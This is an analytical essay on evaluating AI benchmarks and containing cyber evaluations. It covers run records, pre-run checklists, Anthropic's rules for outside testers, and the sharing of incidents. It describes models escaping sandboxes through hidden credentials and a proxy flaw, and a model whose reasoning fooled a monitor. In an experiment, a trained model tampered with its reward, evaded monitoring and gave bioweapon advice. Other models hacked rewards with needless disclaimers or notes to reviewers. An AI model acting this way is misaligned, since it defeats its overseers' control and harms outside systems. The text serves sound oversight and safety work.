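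The same caution applies to maintenance. The form has a field for whether a benchmark is active, deprecated or superseded, and it is empty for every benchmark. But filling it in is voluntary, and the software doesn't look for the information elsewhere, so a benchmark with an empty field may well name a maintainer on its own website. Sokol's form has no field for corrections, so cards based on it can't show how many benchmarks keep a list of corrections.

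Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum answer length from 95.6%. For agent benchmarks, the fields for the agent's plan and its limits were always empty. The list of required settings leaves out hardware, although memory limits alone can change a score, so some of the remaining 3.5% may also be impossible to reproduce.

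The database had results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied 0.0%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report less. They may be right, but some developers describe their set-ups in release notes, so the zero average may be partly because the database missed some of those descriptions.

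### Records of construction and records of runs

A construction record, which the builder writes once for each version, describes the benchmark itself and applies to every model. A run record describes one execution of the benchmark, so the runner needs a new one each time. For example, the construction record should include the memory that Terminal-Bench's builders recommended for a task, and the run record should include whether the runner's system shut down a container for briefly exceeding that amount.

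A user needs both records, and the run record must identify the exact version and subset of the benchmark. Reuel and colleagues cite a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH", which they traced to the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported on one part of MATH-500. A reader who compared it with another model's score on the full MATH benchmark would be comparing results on different sets of questions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that people who run a benchmark keep full logs, including the logs of any model used as a grader. They should also record the model's version, the company hosting it, the settings, the prompts and the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the evaluation code. Each log should have a tag showing whether it comes from a trial or the final run.

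Runners should also record the settings they tried and rejected, because picking the best of several scores inflates the result. In Liu and Han's repeated runs, single-run scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. With that much variation, a runner who tries ten equally good configurations and reports only the best score will overstate the result by about 1.4 points on average. The network advises choosing the settings on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

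The network suggests a version numbering scheme common in software, where the first number changes when the design changes, the second when something is added, and the third when a bug is fixed. This could mislead benchmark users, who may assume that scores are still comparable after a bug fix. Repairs to Terminal-Bench changed some agents' scores by up to 12 points. A builder should probably change the first number whenever a repair affects the grading, or rerun a few models and publish the difference in scores.

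### An audit trail for every leaderboard

In an essay accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would accompany the score and show how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests enforce, and what the builder did about leaks. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part.

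He wants the same from companies that advertise scores on their own private benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It included no results for other companies' models on that benchmark and no information about the tasks or how they were vetted. An audit trail would help, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's description unless an independent reviewer had seen the tasks.

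The second score is the most useful part of the proposal because it would show how much the known faults matter. However, if the unstated requirements are published, a model could learn from the list that a test requires a function called get_annotation. This adds little risk for a public benchmark, because its tests are already public. The builder of a private benchmark could report how many tasks have unstated requirements without disclosing the requirements themselves.

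### A configuration record for every run

An October 2026 commentary in the cybersecurity publication SC Media, prompted by the incidents at Irregular, proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of each run. If an evaluator discovers months later that a test environment had the wrong settings, these records would help identify the affected runs. Each record would include the version of the harness or environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether customers shared the infrastructure, and a reference to the stored evidence.

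With such records, an engineer at Anthropic could have listed within minutes the runs that had internet access, including those that the company's first search for break-ins missed.

That works only if the record describes the network correctly. If the software had copied "no internet access" from the prompt, a search for open networks would have found nothing. The environment's version number is a more dependable record, because it remains useful even when everyone is mistaken about the environment's properties. Once somebody discovers that a version had an open network, the evaluator can look up every run that used that version.

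The commentary proposes giving customers two contractual rights. An evaluator would have to tell a customer about any serious defect in a system that the customer's runs had used, even if another customer's test exposed it. The customer could also ask which of its past runs were affected. Smaller customers would probably benefit most, since the large laboratories can already get such answers from their evaluators. The evaluator would have to disclose only the version and dates, not whose test exposed the defect. It would also have to keep its records long enough to answer these questions, since about seven months passed before anyone noticed the January incident at Anthropic.

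### Official guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, has several documents on this subject, but the most relevant are drafts. It released its draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, but had not published a final version by early December. The guide is voluntary and will remain so when final.

In its draft best practices, NIST asks evaluators to document what a benchmark measures, and whether it measures the ability of interest directly or by proxy (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It also recommends reporting uncertainty. According to a group of Princeton researchers in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST also recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers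 want NIST to make transcripts a prerequisite for judging whether an agent is safe. In τ-bench transcripts, they found that the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores don't reveal.

A second draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), offers forms for datasets and models. A benchmark's questions would fit the dataset form, but its grader and harness might not. NIST took comments until 16 September and described the next revision as "possibly final". Even a final version won't be binding, since NIST plans to submit the text to a standards body, which may develop it into a voluntary standard (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation*, 2026).

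The newest document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's new term. The document concerns studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task.

Outside the United States, the International Network's guidance of July 2026 is advisory and excludes tests of agents. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, sets out principles for all kinds of evaluators but accepts that disclosure practices will vary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to imposing an obligation, because it requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply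 with the AI Act. The code's requirement applies to developers, so it doesn't oblige the builder of a benchmark to publish a list of faults.

### What records cost

Developers most often publish little about a benchmark because they want to keep its contents secret. In October 2026 the company Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It developed the benchmark with NIST's AI centre, now called CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale holds the data back so that models can't learn the questions. That is a good reason to withhold the questions, but Scale can still publish facts about them. It has already disclosed that experts chose them and that reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. It could also disclose how many questions the reviewers rejected, and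 why, without revealing the questions themselves.

A private benchmark also needs a record of who has received its questions. Scale has tested about 30 leading models on DualChem. If it reached any of them through the developer's own service, all 600 questions passed through that developer's servers. The service's terms determine whether the developer may keep the questions, so the record should name the service and state those terms. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, developers in NIST's programme for testing on blind data submit their models to a closed testing environment. This avoids much of the problem because the questions don't have to leave that environment.

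Writing cards by hand is also laborious, according to *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025), which cites a finding that only 14% of AI model cards mention risks and that 96% of those entries are identical. People filling in forms apparently often paste in standard text. Generating cards automatically saves labour, but the software can only check a card against what the builder has published. The paper that introduced SWE-Bench Pro described every task as "human-verified". A card faithful to the paper would repeat that description, although OpenAI later judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken.

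Recording a property that nobody has tested can be worse than recording nothing, because the next user is less likely to check it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness score measures whether information is present, not how rigorous it is, so a benchmark with a full set of false entries would score 100%. One remedy is to state next to each entry who tested the property, how and when, or that the builder only asserted it. For Irregular's environment, an accurate entry for network access would have been "closed, according to the builder; not tested". A customer who read that might have checked by trying to open a web page before the first run.

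## What should be checked before a run, and by whom?

Before the first scored run, the runner can test most of what the builder has only asserted. The order of the tests matters because some are unsafe or uninformative until others have passed. For example, nobody should let a capable model attack anything in an environment, even in a trial, before checking that the network is closed.

| Step | Builder's part | Runner's part | Do not start if |
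|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the version | Supply a version number and a checksum | Recompute the checksum from the files that arrived | The checksums differ |
| 2. Test the network from inside | List every machine, credential and permitted address | Try to connect out from each machine with each credential | A connection succeeds that isn't on the list |
| 3. Run the reference solution | Supply it | Run it several times in the runner's own harness | It ever gets less than full marks |
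| 4. Run an agent that does nothing | Mark the tasks on which doing nothing is correct | Run it on every task | It passes an unmarked task |
| 5. Confirm that the task can be solved and ended | State how long the target stays up | Contact the target at the end of the longest permitted run, and issue the exit command | The target is gone, or the run continues |
| 6. Read trial transcripts | Explain the intended route | Read a few complete attempts | The model fails for a reason unrelated to the task |
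| 7. Repeat after any change | Report changes to tasks, graders or machines | Report changes to the harness, scaffold, model or limits | Nobody has repeated the steps that the change could affect |

### Why neither party's word is enough

The builder can vouch only for the files it sent, and the runner may be using older copies, as Cursor was when it ran SWE-bench containers that still held the bug fixes. Comparing checksums can reveal the difference. A checksum is a short code computed from a set of files, and it changes if anyone alters one of them. A matching checksum doesn't cover anything the environment downloads during a run, so the builder should list those packages and web pages separately.

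Both the builder and the runner need to check the network because each lacks information the other has. The builder may have tested the environment on its own machines, and the runner may install it on others with different settings. The runner may not know which credentials the builder has hidden in the scenario, and Claude Mythos 5 used credentials of that kind to get out. If the specification permits some internet access, the test must confirm that the permitted addresses respond and that a sample of other addresses does not.

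A builder's report that the reference solution passes is weak evidence if it rests on one run. Suppose a fault makes a correct solution fail one time in ten. A single run misses the fault 90% of the time, and five runs miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A solution that worked for the builder can also fail on the runner's equipment, which may have happened with some of the Terminal-Bench tasks that Zhang and colleagues had to exclude.

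The reference solution usually finishes quickly, so running it doesn't show that the target will still be up thirty hours later. The builder decides how long the target stays up and the runner decides how long the model may work, and a mismatch between the two left one of Anthropic's models with nothing to attack. The exit command is usually part of the runner's harness, and a builder can't test it from outside the harness.

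Reading a few transcripts will usually reveal common faults but will probably miss rare break-ins. If a misleading instruction spoils one run in five, ten transcripts will include at least one spoiled run 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The person who built the environment should be available to answer questions, because the person running it may not recognise that a model has left the intended route.

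A script can do everything in the table except the reading and the explaining, and it can run again before every batch. Most of the work falls on whoever first writes the script. Automation helps because the usual objection to a list like this is that it takes too long. Irregular describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, in which it runs at least thousands of simulations.

Laboratories that build their own environments need the same checks. After the incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a break-in outside the test environment.

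### What Anthropic now requires of outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the July disclosures and has since resumed them under new rules. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to these rules, and says that it follows them in its own tests too. It writes that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

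By default, the environment must have no internet access. It may connect only to the service that supplies the model, and the keys to that service must stay outside the environment. Someone has to verify this configuration before every evaluation.

The partner must then have the model under test examine the configuration for weaknesses and try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the attempt, which takes place without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment.

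Testing for escapes can reveal exploitable flaws that a simple connection test misses, since that test detects only open paths. SC Media reports that OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a proxy for a package registry. Anthropic recommends that partners test for escapes at length. Length matters because short tests can miss rare weaknesses. If a model finds a weakness once in 1,000 attempts, 100 trial attempts would miss it about 90% of the time, but the model would probably find it in an evaluation of 3,000 runs.

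Partners must also confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents that can't reach their target often look for other ways to finish. This seems to rule out the impossible tasks that Irregular sometimes sets on purpose, yet Anthropic itself has added a security exercise with no solution inside its scope to its pre-release tests. The requirement is compatible with such tasks if they run only where another model simulates every tool, so the agent can't reach a real system.

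Finally, a monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the exercise. Irregular says that existing monitors flag most legitimate attacks in a hacking test as suspicious. Anthropic's answer is to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it can judge an attack by whether its target is allowed.

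A monitor needs to be tested before the run. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, unlike the offline monitor that accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning. Such reasoning can't affect a fixed rule that ends the run on any outside connection. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models in test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

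Under Anthropic's rules, the partner does the validation, and Anthropic doesn't commit to repeating it or seeing the results. The incidents should have exposed this weakness. Anthropic will again be relying on someone else's word, and a partner that tests the wrong machine will report in good faith that the network is closed.

### Boundaries as instructions

Every prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic also specifies that a prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access".

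The second sentence is a claim about the environment, so it can be false. If a model reads it and then finds a working internet connection, it may conclude that the internet it sees is part of the simulation and that an attack would be harmless. Anthropic thinks its own false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. The sentence also doesn't prohibit using a connection or tell the model what to do if it finds one.

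An instruction not to go online still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because a model that reads it and goes online anyway has disobeyed. If the model was instead told, falsely, that it had no internet access, going online may not have been disobedience, and evaluators then have to work out what the model believed.

Replays of the Opus 4.7 incident support the rule, because an operator's note stopped the attack but evidence that the target was real did not. However, instructions can lose their effect during a long run, as the reminder of scope did within three turns in the Mythos 5 replays. A boundary stated only at the start of a 2,000-action run may therefore be much less effective than one repeated throughout.

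The instruction has to cover actions as well as targets. The UK AI Security Institute's July prompt listed targets but did not define the use of the open internet.

### What the others promised

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing in the following weeks. The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It was also to set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a run, and incident reporting. OpenAI said it would bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to work on shared practices.

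Irregular promised more manual review of what models do, several layers of detection, and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants laboratories and evaluators to agree in advance on a framework for sharing transcripts after an incident. Its main promise to outsiders was an open white paper on best practices, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part in that work.

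Irregular does not appear to have published the white paper by early December 2026. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025), from when the company was called Pattern Labs, gives general advice on designing safety evaluations, but it came out more than a year before the July disclosures.

The closest thing to a shared standard is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October. (The NSA and CISA are the government's signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity agencies.) The document lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Several match Anthropic's rules: prompts should state the scope and any restrictions, operators should be able to stop an agent quickly, and both people and AI systems should test the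 controls before anyone relies on them.

The agencies go further than Anthropic on what to do after a failure. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they say an operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. They also suggest planting canaries, here meaning markers that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that operators should do a structured risk assessment before a run and start only when their leaders are satisfied with the result.

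These ten practices cover containment and incidents but not whether the grader is right, so an organisation could follow them all and still publish a meaningless score. The guidance that government evaluators published in July covers scores but excludes tests of agents. Anyone running an evaluation who wants a single list covering the network, the grader and the exit command still has to assemble it from several sources.

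### Realism or isolation

Irregular says some tests are pointless without controlled internet access, because real attackers can use the internet. Anthropic, the US agencies and the UK institute put more weight on containment, but none rules out internet access. They differ on what a tester must show before access is allowed.

Anthropic's rules require isolation by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs in which the model goes beyond its scope. The US agencies recommend a strict list of permitted addresses where possible, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The UK's AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its July incident and decided to resume them only after tightening control of internet access, introducing live monitoring, and reassessing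 how it designs the tests and their environments. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had met these conditions and could resume most of its work.

Irregular's conditions are looser. It wants to document each test's set-up with the customer and recheck the environment before each run, but it has not said what evidence would justify opening the network for a particular test. The white paper was presumably meant to cover this.

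Irregular is right that isolation affects what a score means. A model that breaks into a target on a closed network can do at least that much, but a failure there doesn't show that a model is safe to release, because it might have succeeded with a tool or a description of a flaw from the internet. Laboratories commission these tests largely to support decisions about release, where underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them.

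A builder can give the model a local, read-only copy of much of what an attacker takes from the internet, such as tools, documentation and published vulnerabilities. The harm in 2026 came from other uses of the network, such as uploading a package, logging in to strangers' systems and writing to real people. A builder can imitate the services involved, but only imperfectly, and a model may notice the imitation.

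If a model notices that its target is fake, that can ruin a test of how it behaves, but it probably matters little in a capability test, because the model then has less reason to hold back. Isolation with good local copies therefore seems the right default for capability tests, which is what Irregular was running. A tester who opens the network anyway should have to show that a monitor can stop a run in time. Even a gateway doesn't remove the risk, since the proxy that OpenAI's models exploited was a kind of gateway.

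### Faulty environments in training

Laboratories also use environments to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader that passes wrong work inflates benchmark scores, and in training it rewards the model for taking shortcuts.

Anthropic had trouble with such faults well before July. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no mention of a reviewer. The model was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. It had also discovered that some runs were misconfigured and had trained on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it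 could teach a model to hide its thinking.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, introduced a specification for environments and rewards, and asked the owners of each environment to test and repair their own. In addition to the owners' tests, it required every repaired environment to pass a new review before going back into training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair.

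The true share of faulty environments was probably higher. Anthropic admits that its detection misses some faults, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anyone who relies on people to sort an automated auditor's findings faces the same risk, because reviewers who have seen many false alarms come to expect them. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Before dismissing one, reviewers could simply try the suspected shortcut and see whether the grader accepts it.

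To study the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments with exploitable flaws. Its monitors had caught models exploiting some of these environments in earlier training, and reviewers had found that the others could be exploited. Anthropic then tested the trained model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the summer's incidents, with another language model simulating every tool.

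The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated internal and third-party systems. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, to give advice on building biological weapons. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

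The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that training on exploitable tasks can make a model reckless well outside those tasks. It doesn't show how large the effect is in practice, because every environment in the experiment had a flaw, while only somewhat more than a tenth of the production mix did. Anthropic suspects that leftover flaws contributed to its own incidents, but its later analysis only partly supports this. The analysis found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the behaviour did not become more common as training went on.

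### Who answers for a fault

The commentary in SC Media explains that most AI testing contracts cover a single engagement, so the evaluator must report a problem only if it affects the customer's own data, passwords or systems. It proposes a wider duty that also covers faults in shared systems. Under that duty, the notice should identify the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, and the evidence nobody has examined yet.

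Anthropic's August rules include no such duty. They require a monitor to alert a person, but they set no deadline for telling Anthropic, the evaluator's other customers or the owner of any system a model has entered. OpenAI promised clearer notification procedures. A contract could also assign each step in the table above to one party. That party would have to send the other the output of the check, such as the log of failed connections, instead of a statement that the check took place.

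The US agencies' definitions would help in drafting such a clause. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. An open network that a tester discovers before any model uses it would arguably qualify. The agencies ask organisations to share near-misses with the government voluntarily, but existing legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents still apply.

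After a serious incident, the parties that made the mistakes also hold most of the evidence. In July METR set out the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs.

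METR had published no findings from this investigation by early December. In November it published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this was a separate project.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an evaluator can have access to evidence it cannot publish. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that they rested on redacted material. METR had weaker terms for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's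 own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not ask for any redactions.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners asked for stricter terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and have no other significant business with the company they assess. Under the last condition, a firm that sells tests to a laboratory could not also investigate that laboratory's incidents. Investigators may still have editorial control when trade secrets are redacted, if they can say what is missing. But an incident report that did not explain how the network came to be open would be of little use to others who run such tests.

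None of this is compulsory so far in the United States. In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that outside evaluators still have no uniform rules and far less power than the companies they assess.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of developers, whose evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code also sets standards for evaluators' access to models. The pre-run checks mostly test internal validity. If the target had shut down or the grader rejected the reference solution, the result would not show what the model can do, whoever built the environment. A developer that relies on an outside company's test would therefore need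 that company's evidence for each check to defend the score, and should ask for it when signing the contract.
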